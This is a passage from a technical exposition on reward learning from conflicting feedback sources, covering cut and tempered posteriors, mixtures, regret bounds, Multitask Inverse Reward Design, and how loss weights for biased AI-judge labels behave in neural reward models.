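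The theorem applies to the one-weight example without a bias parameter, where the pooled estimate stays at 0.89 and the cut estimate converges to 0 as both sources grow in proportion. Adding a constant bias θ makes the model correct, and the theorem no longer applies because enough data from both sources would also bring the pooled posterior to the truth. The theorem would apply again if drivers were more aggressive in heavy traffic and the learner assumed a constant θ.

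With a moderate bias and little data, it is less clear which posterior is better. In the example, pooling and discarding had equal errors when the bias was 0.42. With 100 times as much data from both sources, this break-even bias would fall to 0.042, so large-sample theory with a fixed bias would always favour the cut. To study the uncertain cases, Frazier and Nott let the misspecification shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, which keeps the bias comparable to the standard error. They prove that the cut estimate of φ then has no bias at this scale, while the pooled estimate has an unknown bias but less variance.

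They use this trade-off to build a semi-modular posterior that differs from Carmona and Nicholls's. Instead of tempering a likelihood, it mixes the two finished posteriors for φ:

$$p_\omega(\phi)=(1-\omega)\,p(\phi\mid Z)+\omega\,p(\phi\mid Z,Y).$$

The learner then infers θ from the suspect data given φ, as in a cut. If $V_{\text{cut}}$ and $V_{\text{pool}}$ are the covariance matrices of φ under the two posteriors and $\bar\phi_{\text{cut}}$ and $\bar\phi_{\text{pool}}$ are the means, the usual mixing weight is

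$$\omega=\min\left\{1,\;\frac{\operatorname{tr}(V_{\text{cut}}-V_{\text{pool}})}{\|\bar\phi_{\text{cut}}-\bar\phi_{\text{pool}}\|^2}\right\},$$

or zero if the numerator is negative. The trace tr adds up the variances, so the numerator is the precision that pooling would gain, and the denominator measures how far it would move the estimate. Under gross misspecification, the numerator shrinks with more data and the denominator doesn't, so the mixture reverts to the cut.

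Frazier and Nott conclude that the cut's point estimates are inadmissible, meaning that some other estimator's average error is never higher and sometimes lower. This holds under mild misspecification if there are enough reward weights. For squared error in φ with no source parameters, the total variance that pooling removes must be more than twice the reduction in any single direction. The usual mixing weight requires the total to be at least four times that reduction, which means at least four reward weights if pooling helps each one equally.

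The single-weight example does not meet this condition. In that example, the mixture's mean gives the suspect source roughly the same share as leave-one-out cross-validation did, so the mean also does worse than the cut posterior when the bias is 1.

In the earlier case of ten reward weights, where the suspect source overstates only the weight on speed, the total squared error is 1.60 for the cut, 0.97 for pooling and about 0.9 for the mixture's mean. The guarantee covers this total, not each weight. The mixture still overstates speed by about as much as the learned η did, so its error on that weight is larger than the cut's. A designer who cares mainly about speed could base ω on that weight alone, but the guarantee does not hold when only one weight counts.

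The choice of target had a large effect on ω when Frazier and Nott reanalysed the Mesopotamian farming data. They got a full cut when they based ω on the effect of settlement size, and values from 0.2 to 1 when they based it on individual sites. Carmona and Nicholls had used predictive accuracy to choose a weight close to full pooling.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one simulation, Frazier and Nott estimated how noisy one group's observations were when that group had an unusual average. With five observations per group, the error was 87 for pooling and 0.105 for both the cut posterior and the mixture. With 50 observations per group and a much less unusual average, the error was 0.0055 for pooling, 0.0051 for the cut posterior and 0.0037 for the mixture.

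The gain applies to the mixture's mean, not to the whole distribution, although Frazier and Nott state their theorem for the loss averaged over the posterior. When the bias is large, the mixture puts a small probability on the pooled posterior, but the squared distance from there to the truth is large enough that the product of the two doesn't vanish as the bias grows. In the one-weight example, with both sample means at their expected values, the average squared distance from the true φ is 0.16 under the cut posterior and 0.28 under the mixture. A robot that acts on the posterior mean can benefit from the mixture, but one that samples rewards from the posterior, or plans for bad cases within it, may do worse.

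### Whether the intervals can be trusted

Frazier and Nott also warn that the mixture's intervals are not calibrated when ω is above zero. Under mild misspecification, only the cut posterior's intervals for φ contain the true value as often as they should.

Pompe, Kasprzak and Jacob (2021) prove in *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap* that in large samples the cut posterior approaches a normal distribution. This distribution is centred on the estimate found by fitting φ to the trusted data and then fitting θ with φ fixed at that value. Its spread, which sets the width of the intervals for θ, matches the real variability of that estimate if both models describe their own noise correctly and the two sources' errors are uncorrelated. For the spread of φ alone to match, only the trusted model has to be right.

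The test used 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 pairs of observations, one from each source. The suspect model left out a constant. In one scenario, the noise was otherwise as assumed. In the other, the paired errors had a covariance of 0.5 and the suspect source had twice the assumed variance.

| 95% intervals for | Cut, noise as assumed | Cut, noise misspecified | Bootstrap, noise misspecified |
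|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| θ | 93% | 90% | 94% |
| φ + θ | 93% | 84% | 94% |

The last row would be a concern for a self-driving car that uses φ + θ to predict human drivers. Errors could be correlated if the same people gave the demonstrations and the comparisons, and a misunderstanding affected both.

The last column uses what Pompe and colleagues call the posterior bootstrap. For each draw, the learner gives every observation a random weight from an exponential distribution, finds the φ that maximises the weighted trusted log-posterior, and then finds the best θ for that φ. Paired observations share a weight, which preserves their correlation, while independent sources get separate weights. Thousands of repetitions give a distribution whose intervals have the right coverage in large samples. The method replaces sampling with optimisation, and the draws can run in parallel.

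These percentages describe how often the intervals contain the value that the two-step fit converges to, which can differ from the truth. In the simulation, the real slope was 1, but the missing constant pushed the fitted θ towards 1.5, so the bootstrap intervals covered 1.5 about 94% of the time. A reward learner could likewise get a well-calibrated interval for a bias parameter that doesn't measure the demonstrators' real bias.

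### From reward error to regret

People care about regret, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward, more than about errors in φ. For linear rewards, a short argument connects the two. Let $f^*$ be the features of the best available behaviour and $\hat f$ those of the behaviour that the agent picks because it maximises the inferred reward $\hat\phi\cdot f$. Where outcomes are random, these are average features. The regret is

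$$\phi\cdot(f^*-\hat f)=(\phi-\hat\phi)\cdot(f^*-\hat f)+\hat\phi\cdot(f^*-\hat f).$$

The last term can't be positive, because $\hat f$ is the agent's favourite. If $F$ is the largest distance between the features of any two available behaviours, then

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;F\,\|\phi-\hat\phi\|.$$

With the cap, this becomes

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;F\left(\|\phi-\hat\phi_Z\|+\frac{\eta m\beta B}{\lambda}\right).$$

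In the example, suspect comparisons that count as one label can add at most $0.16F$ to the bound. If the agent's plan is ε worse than the best plan under the inferred reward, the bound rises by ε. Multiplying $\hat\phi$ by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour the agent prefers, so the designer can use whichever multiple of $\hat\phi$ is closest to φ. An error in overall scale alone therefore causes no regret.

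The bound can be far from the actual regret. With speed as the only feature and a true weight of 0, every way of driving is equally good, so even the pooled estimate of 0.89 does no harm. Suppose the passenger also values distance from other cars, with a weight of 1 that the learner already knows. Driving fast adds 1 unit of speed but loses 0.5 units of distance, so it is worse by 0.5. The car drives fast only if its estimate of the speed weight is above 0.5. The following results are over repeated data collections with the direct readings from the original example.

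| Weight η | Mean squared error | Chance that the car drives fast | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | nearly 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 40% | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 15% | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.16 | 11% | 0.05 |

Setting η to 0.02 gives a lower squared error than discarding the suspect source, but slightly more regret. The remaining bias moves the estimate towards the point where the car changes its behaviour, which raises regret more than the reduction in variance lowers it. If the bias pointed the other way, tempering would reduce both squared error and regret. The best weight for estimating the reward may therefore not be the best for acting on it.

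### Rewards that the feedback cannot distinguish

The regret bound is useful only if the trusted data determine φ in the directions that matter to the agent. If no trusted comparison involved a cyclist, the weight on passing cyclists safely depends on the prior and the suspect source. An error in that weight causes no regret on a motorway without cyclists, but it could cause a great deal in a city.

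More general rewards have ambiguities that no amount of feedback can remove. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterise the changes to a reward function that leave the ranking of all policies the same in a given environment. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The reward can change by any combination of the following:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
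- potential shaping, which gives each state a score, then adds the discounted score of the state the agent enters and subtracts the score of the one it leaves
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward

These differences are harmless until the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for either outcome, and another gives 2 for the first and 0 for the second. Both average 1, so they predict the same behaviour from a Boltzmann demonstrator. If the second outcome becomes nine times as likely as the first, the averages become 1 and 0.2, and the agent may choose differently depending on which reward it learned.

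Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three standard models of demonstrators, even if exactly right about the person, can guarantee the right optimal policies after a change in how actions lead to outcomes or how strongly the agent discounts the future. Changing only the starting state is safe. A linear reward with a few known features may rule out the ambiguous alternatives. If it does, its weights carry over to the new environment, but the designer still has to recalculate $F$ and check that the trusted data cover the features that matter there.

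### When the trusted source is wrong too

Every guarantee so far measures distance from the trusted estimate or assumes that the trusted model is right. Skalse and Abate analyse what happens when the model is wrong, for a learner with unlimited demonstrations. Such a learner settles on a reward that would produce the observed behaviour if its model of the person were correct. They call the model robust to an error if the learned reward is still equivalent to the true one, meaning that the two rank all policies the same way or have the same optimal policies.

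A learner that assumes perfectly optimal demonstrators is not robust to any error. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice recovers the full ranking only if the person is a Boltzmann chooser, though its β can be wrong. If the learner needs only the optimal policies, the person need only take every action with some probability, with the best actions the most probable in every state. A learner that assumes maximum causal entropy, another common model, recovers the full ranking only if it is wrong about nothing except the amount of randomness.

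Someone who often makes careless mistakes can meet the looser condition, but the aggressive driver can't, because the driver's most probable action is not the one they would want the car to take. A short-sighted person fails for a related reason. Skalse and Abate show that assuming the wrong discount rate can change the optimal policies under any of these models, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

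These results require exact equivalence, so they don't show how much reward a learner would lose from a small error. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct policies, but leave the analysis to future work. The results' tolerance for a wrong β also applies only to a single source. When a learner combines sources, a wrong β puts the sources on different scales, and the combined reward can rank behaviours wrongly even if each source alone would rank them correctly.

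Neither the cap nor the cut helps if the trusted source is bad. More data from that source increase λ, which holds the reward closer to the wrong value. The designer could temper the trusted source too, since Frazier and Nott allow each source its own weight. If the prior is flat, halving the trusted source's weight also halves λ, which doubles the cap on the suspect source's influence. Tempering the trusted source makes sense if its model understates random noise, but it doesn't correct a bias.

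Cutting off the suspect source can give a larger error than pooling if the designer trusts the wrong source. In the one-weight example, suppose the 25 trusted readings are biased upward by 1 and the 50 suspect readings are unbiased. The cut then gives a mean squared error of 1.16, while ordinary pooling gives 0.03. When the suspect readings were the biased ones, the errors were 0.16 for the cut and 0.81 for pooling.

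## When neither source can be named as the trusted one

Cutting and one-sided tempering both require someone to say which source is sound, and sometimes nobody can. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake, to show that either model of her could be the faulty one. A learner that assumes she means what she says and one that assumes she chooses well will confidently reach different conclusions, and at least one will be wrong. Her words would mislead the first if she only wants to impress her friends, and her choices would mislead the second if she wants to eat healthily but gives in at weak moments.

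### Multiplying and mixing

A designer who doubts both sources equally might temper both by the same amount. In the one-weight example, this never moves the estimate, because η cancels:

$$\frac{6.25\eta\times 0+50\eta\times 1}{6.25\eta+50\eta}\approx 0.89.$$

Setting η to 0.1 for both sources raises the standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.42 and gives a 95% interval from 0.06 to 1.72. The interval still excludes 0, the first source's answer, and extends well beyond the values the second source supports. The estimate is close to 1, the second source's answer, only because that source has higher precision, and higher precision is not evidence that the source is right.

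Multiplying likelihoods looks for values that both sources find plausible. If one source is simply wrong, there may be no such value. The alternative is to compute a separate posterior from each source and mix them:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(\phi)=\tfrac12\,p(\phi\mid Z)+\tfrac12\,p(\phi\mid Y).$$

Frazier and Nott's mixture, described in the previous section, combines the cut posterior with the pooled one, so it still needs a trusted source. The mixture in this section treats the two sources alike.

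| Combination | Mean | Standard deviation | Density at φ = 0 | Density at φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply at full weight | 0.89 | 0.13 | almost 0 | 2.11 |
| Multiply, both tempered at 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Mix half and half | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 1.43 |

The mixture has one peak near 0 and another near 1. At every φ, its density is at least half the higher of the two single-source densities, so the learner can never rule out an answer that either source supports.

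*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that an equal mixture and a product with both sources tempered at 0.5 each have a log-density at least as high, at every point, as the average of the separate log-densities. In the example, that average at φ = 0 is −12.0. The mixture scores −0.7 and the tempered product −10.4, but full-weight pooling scores −21.1, which is below the average. The guarantee is weak when one source is badly wrong, because that source lowers the average. In tests on ensembles of ten image or text classifiers, neither approach was consistently better. Those classifiers differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training data, so they did not conflict as Alice's words and choices do.

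Mixing also has a drawback. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that mixing before an update gives a different result from mixing after it. Suppose the learner later receives 25 reliable readings with standard deviation 2 and an average of 0. If it updates each posterior separately and mixes them equally again, half the belief stays on the wrong answer. If it updates the mixture itself, the first source's posterior rises to a 92% share, because it gave the new readings about 12 times the probability density. Updating the mixture is right for a learner that believes one of the two sources is sound. Products avoid the problem if the tempering weights sum to one, as *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains. If both weights are 0.1, they sum to 0.2, so readings that enter before the combination get only a fifth of their proper weight.

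### What a combined distribution should do

Krasheninnikov and colleagues start from two finished reward functions, one from each source, both linear in known features. They want a distribution over rewards for an agent that has to act now but can learn more later. Such an agent should earn reward, ask useful questions and avoid destroying options that it may turn out to need. They derive four desiderata from these aims:

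- **Independent errors.** Each source may be wrong about different features, so the distribution should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one input or the other.
- **Intermediate trade-offs.** Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest. The distribution should include rewards that favour the flights in between, so that the assistant knows to ask.
- **Informativeness.** If both inputs lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too. The strong version applies this to each feature separately.
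- **Balance.** The behaviours that the two inputs recommend should be about equally common, even if one input uses much larger numbers.

The first and third desiderata can conflict. The more a learner trusts what the inputs agree on, the less protected it is when both inputs are wrong about it.

### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), builds on an earlier idea. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a reward function that a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants, not as its definition. Let $\bar f(\tilde\phi)$ be the average features of the behaviour that results from optimising a written reward $\tilde\phi$ in the training environment. They assume that

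$$P(\tilde\phi\mid\phi)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,\phi\cdot\bar f(\tilde\phi)\big),$$

so designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour where they test them. If the training environment contains no lava, the written weight on lava provides no evidence about what the designer wants there.

MIRD applies this reasoning to two rewards, $\tilde\phi_1$ and $\tilde\phi_2$, as if each were adequate for some task. To draw one reward from the combined distribution, the learner does the following:

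1. Draw a mixing share $b$ between 0 and 1 from a beta distribution. The experiments used Beta(0.5, 0.5), which favours shares near the two ends.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. For each one, optimise $\tilde\phi_1$ with probability $b$ and $\tilde\phi_2$ otherwise, using a planner that is slightly noisy.
3. Find the single reward that best explains the whole set, using maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This method looks for a reward whose own noisy-optimal behaviour has the same average features as the trajectories.

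Repeating these steps gives as many draws as the learner needs. Because of the matching in step 3, every reward φ in the distribution satisfies

$$\bar f(\phi)=\alpha\,\bar f(\tilde\phi_1)+(1-\alpha)\,\bar f(\tilde\phi_2)$$

for some α between 0 and 1. The true return is the true weights multiplied by these features, so it must lie between the true returns of the two inputs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that no reward in the distribution yields a worse true return than the worse input. By the same argument, none yields a better return than the better input.

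The theorem assumes that the agent stays in the same environment and plans with the same noise as the simulation. The proof also assumes that the simulated trajectories have exactly the average features of the policies that produced them, which is only approximately true of a small set. The theorem covers an agent that follows a single reward drawn from the distribution, not an agent that plans with the average of many draws.

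Averaging reward weights directly offers no such protection. In a small example from the paper, one input rewards only the first of three features and the other rewards only the second. Optimising either input leads to a state that also has the third feature, but optimising their average leads to a state that lacks it. If people care about the third feature, optimising the average is worse than optimising either input. MIRD avoids this because all its simulated trajectories have the third feature.

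MIRD fails the first two desiderata because it considers each of the two inputs only as a whole. A variant, MIRD-IF (for independent features), simulates behaviour from every feature-by-feature combination of the inputs. This variant satisfies both desiderata but loses the strong form of informativeness.

### Seven methods in a kitchen

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared seven methods in a gridworld where an agent can irreversibly turn flour into dough or pasta, and dough into cake or toast. The agent's planning rule discouraged actions that would reduce its ability to pursue the rewards in the distribution later. Each result in the table held across five random seeds.

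| Method | How it combines the inputs | Inputs disagree: cake or toast | Both inputs favour cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Adds them into one reward | Makes cake or toast | Makes cake |
| Gaussian | Normal distribution around their average | Keeps the flour | Makes nothing |
| CC-in | Random weighted averages of the two | Makes dough | Makes cake |
| CC-indep | Random weighted averages of all feature-by-feature combinations | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |
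| Uniform points | One such combination, picked at random | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |
| MIRD | Explains mixed behaviour from the two | Makes dough | Makes cake |
| MIRD-IF | Explains mixed behaviour from all combinations | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |

In the disagreement test, one input gave cake a weight of 3 and the other gave toast a weight of 3, while both gave pasta a weight of 1. If both large weights are errors, pasta is best and the agent should keep its flour. But neither input would ever lead to pasta, so an agent that trusts their agreement on this should make dough and then wait. The researchers scored the same setup once for each desideratum, and the methods that passed one test failed the other. The experiment can't determine which methods are better, because that depends on how the designer expects the sources to fail.

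When both inputs favoured cake, the Gaussian method still gave the weight on cake a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71. This left about a 22% chance that people dislike cake, which was enough to stop the agent from baking.

A third test gave toast a weight of 1 in one input and varied the other input's weight on cake from 0.01 to 0.7. The agent should make dough and stop, even though toast has the larger weight. The additive method always made toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF made toast least often, but sometimes did nothing. If every simulated trajectory happens to make toast, the inference step can assign negative weights to cake and dough, and the agent then avoids making dough.

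These tests mostly illustrate properties that follow from how the methods work. They measured behaviour in one small kitchen, not how much true return an agent would lose. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test active learning, the main use for intermediate trade-offs. They also assumed a linear reward, known dynamics and a list of all possible states. In a realistic environment, every draw from MIRD would need its own run of inverse reinforcement learning, which could take too much computation to be practical.

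MIRD also doesn't account for how much evidence supports each input, because it takes two reward vectors instead of two posteriors. A designer could draw each reward vector from its source's posterior before simulating, though the paper doesn't test this.

### What breadth costs

Mixing protects the learner against trusting the wrong source. In the one-weight example, suppose either that the first source is right and φ = 0, or that the second is right and φ = 1. The mean squared errors of the estimates are:

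| Rule | First source right | Second source right |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the first source | 0.16 | 1.16 |
| Use only the second source | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Multiply, with any common weight | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Mix half and half | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Mixing has the lowest worst case, but someone who knew which source was right could do much better. It also wastes information when both sources are sound. If their means agreed exactly, the mixture would have a standard deviation of 0.30, compared with 0.13 for pooling and 0.14 for the second source alone.

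Baur and colleagues recently showed how much joint learning can gain when the feedback models are right. They compared MAVRL, which learns from all the feedback types together, with a simple average of reward functions learned separately from each type. On a scale where 100 is near-optimal, averaging scored between 47 and 94 in four environments, while MAVRL with all four types scored between 93.5 and 100. Averaging rewards is cruder than mixing posteriors, because the separate rewards may be on different scales. When they misspecified all four types at once, MAVRL kept only 43% and 50% of its normal return in two of the three gridworlds. Those faults were mostly extra noise, so the test doesn't show what happens when two sources confidently disagree.

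A broad belief also makes it harder to act. *Distributed Estimation using Bayesian Consensus Filtering* (2014) notes that a mixture typically has several peaks, so no estimate is clearly preferred. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that an agent maximising expected reward acts exactly as it would if the mean reward were certain, so it ignores the peaks. The car from the previous section should drive fast only if φ is above 0.5. The mixture's mean is 0.5, so the car would be indifferent.

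Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this breadth by having their robot plan for the worst reward among its samples. It avoided lava that the designer had forgotten to mention, but they warn that such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) takes a related approach, minimising the worst-case loss over the rewards consistent with the feedback. It addresses feedback that is too limited to identify the reward, rather than sources that conflict. In the car example, the worst-case loss is 0.5 both for driving fast (if φ is 0) and for driving slowly (if φ is 1), so this rule doesn't settle the choice either.

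A broad posterior is most useful when the agent can ask questions. Under the mixture, learning the true φ before choosing a speed would add 0.26 units of reward on average. Under the posterior with both sources tempered at 0.1, it would add only 0.04, because that posterior already favors driving fast with fairly high confidence. By keeping both answers plausible, the mixture gives the car a reason to check with its passenger. If nobody is available to answer, the mixture mostly makes the car hesitate.

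### Grounds for naming a trusted source

More of the same feedback won't show which source to trust. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that a person's behaviour and a preference for simple explanations aren't enough to separate what the person wants from how they fall short of it, because some explanations that nobody would accept are nearly as simple as the simplest one that fits. The paper concludes that the learner needs normative assumptions, made in advance, about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or a likely reward. Alice's statements are also behaviour, so learning from them as well as from her choices doesn't remove the need for these assumptions.

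The calibration on known rewards described earlier can reveal a faulty model of a source, but it would miss a weakness for cake that Alice shows only at home.

A third source can help show which of two disagreeing sources is biased. Suppose each source has a 20% chance of bias, independently of the others, and biases are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the one-weight example, the disagreement between the two sources raises the probability of bias to 38% for each, even though the second source has more readings. If a third source as precise as the first also gives an estimate of 0, the probability that the second source is biased rises to 76%, and the probability for each of the others falls to 19%.

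This calculation assumes that the sources' biases are independent. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), which reviews methods for judging sources that make conflicting factual claims, lists independence between sources as a common assumption. If the third source is a questionnaire about healthy eating, Alice may want to impress its readers too, so its agreement with her stated wish is weak evidence that the wish is sincere. Many of the methods also assume that a source is equally reliable on every question, but Alice may be candid about flights and not about food.

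With enough sources, a learner can estimate their reliability without any known answers. *SLiMFast* (2015) proves an error bound that shrinks as sources are added and as more of them cover the same questions. The proof assumes that every source is right more often than chance, and a strong shared bias can violate that assumption on the questions where it matters.

Audited labels provide more direct evidence. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (2015) estimates how often each source is right or wrong from a subset of claims whose truth is known. A reward-learning team could similarly select some of the comparisons on which its sources disagree, let people experience both options, and ask them again after they have had time to reflect. In the one-weight example, 25 audited readings with standard deviation 2 and an average of 1 would raise the second source's share of the mixture from 50% to 86%.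 The team can also use the audited labels as a small trusted source for choosing a tempering weight.

An audit helps only if the considered answers don't share the original fault. It also assumes that considered answers reveal more about what people want than impulsive ones. The designer should state this normative assumption, because someone who thinks Alice's choice of cake shows what she really wants would audit her differently.

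## Applying the weights in neural reward models

Reward models for language models are usually large neural networks, and computing a posterior over all their weights is rarely practical. A team that wants to temper a suspect source can multiply that source's training loss by η instead. Let φ now stand for all the weights of the network. The usual loss for a comparison is the cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the person's answer. With $n$ trusted labels $z_i$ and $m$ suspect labels $y_j$, the network minimises

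$$L(\phi)=-\log p(\phi)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(z_i\mid\phi)-\eta\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(y_j\mid\phi).$$

The power posterior is proportional to $e^{-L(\phi)}$, so the φ that minimises this loss maximises the posterior. The first term of the loss comes from the prior. L2 regularisation, the common penalty on the squared size of the network's weights, corresponds to a normal prior centred at zero.

A single trained network gives the peak but not the spread around it. In the one-weight example, the trusted source gives 0 ± 0.40 and the suspect source 1 ± 0.14, a difference of 2.4 standard deviations. Two networks trained on the separate sources would return only 0 and 1, and the designer couldn't tell whether the difference was due to chance. A network trained on both would return 0.89, with no warning that the sources conflict. Training several networks on resampled data gives a rough measure of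 spread but takes several times as much computation.

### Human labels and a larger set of AI labels

Teams often have a small set of answer pairs compared by humans and a much larger set in which a language model picked the better answer. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that AI judges favour longer answers, answers shown first and answers from models similar to themselves. The human labels are therefore the natural trusted source, and a team could proceed as follows.

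1. Reserve some human comparisons for testing, keeping all those for the same prompt together.
2. Choose several values for ηm, the number of labels that the AI set should count as, and include 0.
3. Convert each value into a coefficient on the AI loss that allows for how the training batches are drawn.
4. Train a network at each setting and score it on the held-out human labels, using the cross-validation rule given earlier.
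5. Ask the AI judge to label the human-labelled pairs too, and look for patterns in the disagreements.

The third step matters because sampling can change the weight without anyone noticing. Suppose each batch contains $q_Z$ human and $q_Y$ AI comparisons, and the code multiplies each AI loss by $c$. The weight that the AI labels really get is

$$\eta=c\,\frac{q_Y/m}{q_Z/n}.$$

Suppose a team has 1,000 human labels and 20,000 AI labels. If each batch is half human labels and half AI labels, $c=0.1$ gives η = 0.005, so the AI labels together count as much as 100 human labels. If the team instead shuffles all the data together and keeps $c=0.1$, the AI labels count as much as 2,000 human labels.

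Dividing each batch's loss by the total weight in that batch causes a similar problem. In shuffled batches of 64, about 4% would contain no human labels. In those batches, the division cancels η and restores the AI labels to full weight. Dividing by the same number in every batch avoids this.

To compare different weights, suppose only two features matter, length and accuracy. The AI judge is right about accuracy but overstates the weight on length by 0.2, so it picks the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. Each pair differs by one unit on both features, in independent directions, and the answers are close enough in reward that each comparison provides nearly the maximum information. The normal approximation then gives these root mean squared errors.

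| AI labels count as | η | Coefficient $c$, half-and-half batches | Error on length | Error on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.058 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.032 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 20 | 0.191 | 0.014 |

A team that adds the average loss on each source gets the setting in the third row, which may not be what it intended. The best weight for length is close to 0.005, but at that weight the learner gets almost none of the information about accuracy in the AI labels.

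Held-out loss is a weak test for this kind of bias. Raising the weight on the AI labels from zero to full increases the expected loss by only about 0.004 per comparison, which is roughly one standard error even if cross-validation uses all 1,000 human labels. Examining the disagreements is more informative because it shows the team what the bias is as well as that there is one. Suppose the judge labels the same 1,000 pairs, disagrees with people on 200 of them, and favours the longer answer in 125 of those. If length made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

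### When loss weights fail

All of this assumes that the network cannot fit every label. A large network may be able to, and the loss weights can then lose nearly all their effect.

The finding comes from work on ordinary classifiers. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to that number. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as networks trained with the same weights from different random starting points (78%). The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases.

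The cross-entropy explains why. Once a comparison's predicted gap Δ is large and in the right direction, its loss is about $e^{-\Delta}$, and a weight of 0.005 turns this into

$$0.005\,e^{-\Delta}\approx e^{-(\Delta+5.3)}.$$

The weight has the same effect as adding 5.3 to the gap, which is a large change when gaps are around 1 but a very small one when they are in the hundreds. If the network can fit every label, it can keep reducing the loss by making all the gaps larger, so the weights matter less as the gaps grow. For linear models, earlier theory that Byrd and Lipton cite shows that the decision boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, regardless of the weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of the effect.

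For a reward model, this means that a team could train to convergence with η = 0.005 and get almost the same network as with η = 1. Setting η to 0 still works, because it removes the labels. The weight also keeps its effect where a human and the AI judge gave opposite answers about the same pair, since no network can fit both. With one label from each, the loss is smallest at a reward gap of $\log(1/\eta)$ in the human's favour. The cap on the suspect source's influence doesn't help here, because it relied on trusted data that constrain the parameters in every direction, and 1,000 comparisons leave many directions unconstrained in a flexible network.

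Regularisation does not reliably restore the weights' lost effect. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation restored some of it, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. The strength of the weights' effect then depended on the size of the L2 penalty, so a designer would have to tune the penalty to get the intended effect from the weights. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading on synthetic data and photographs. On its separable synthetic data, even L2 regularisation made little difference to the final boundary.

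Stopping early has better support. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but not the rare ones until step 183. With weights that favoured the rare digits, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. They then analysed a simplified model with squared loss, where the time needed to learn each distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the weighted data. In this model, the weights change the order of learning but not the end point.

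With two feedback sources, this suggests that a reward model would learn a preference that dominates 20,000 AI labels, such as one for length, early in training unless a low weight delayed it. Stopping training when the loss on held-out human labels starts to rise could then preserve the effect of the weight. Neither the theory nor the digit experiment involved a reward learner, though predicting the result of a comparison is also a two-class classification problem.

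Another option is to reduce what the network can fit by retraining only its last layer. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose loss weights for this kind of retraining when there are more data points than parameters. A team could freeze a trained network's features and fit a new last layer with the human labels at full weight and the AI labels at weight η.

Using fewer AI labels limits their influence even if the network fits all of them, but it wastes information. In the example, using 100 randomly chosen AI labels at full weight would give an error on length of 0.063, the same as using none, while tempering all 20,000 would give 0.060. Choosing a random subset adds noise, which tempering avoids.

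Whichever remedy a team uses, it can check whether the weight has an effect by copying Byrd and Lipton's comparison. The team trains one network at the chosen η and another at η = 1, then counts how often they rank the two answers in a new pair differently. If their rankings differ no more often than those of two networks trained at the same η from different random starting points, the weight has no detectable effect.

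### Blocking gradients as a cut

A cut doesn't depend on a weight, so a flexible network can't undo it. To build one, a team trains the reward $R_\phi$ on human labels alone and then freezes it. It adds a second output, $h_\theta$, that belongs only to the AI source, and trains this on the AI labels using the model

$$P(\text{AI judge prefers }A)=\sigma\big(R_\phi(A)-R_\phi(B)+h_\theta(A)-h_\theta(B)\big).$$

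Training adjusts a network by following gradients, which measure how the loss changes with each of its parameters. Machine-learning software can block gradients at any chosen point, so both parts can also train in one run as long as the gradient from the AI loss never reaches φ. The second output corresponds to the source parameters θ. If it gives high values to long answers, the judge rewards length more than people do.

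One frozen network understates the uncertainty about θ, as freezing φ at its best estimate did in the earlier example. To include the missing uncertainty, the team can train several reward networks on resampled human labels and fit a separate AI output for each. This follows the pattern of nested MCMC, with each reward network standing in for a draw of φ.

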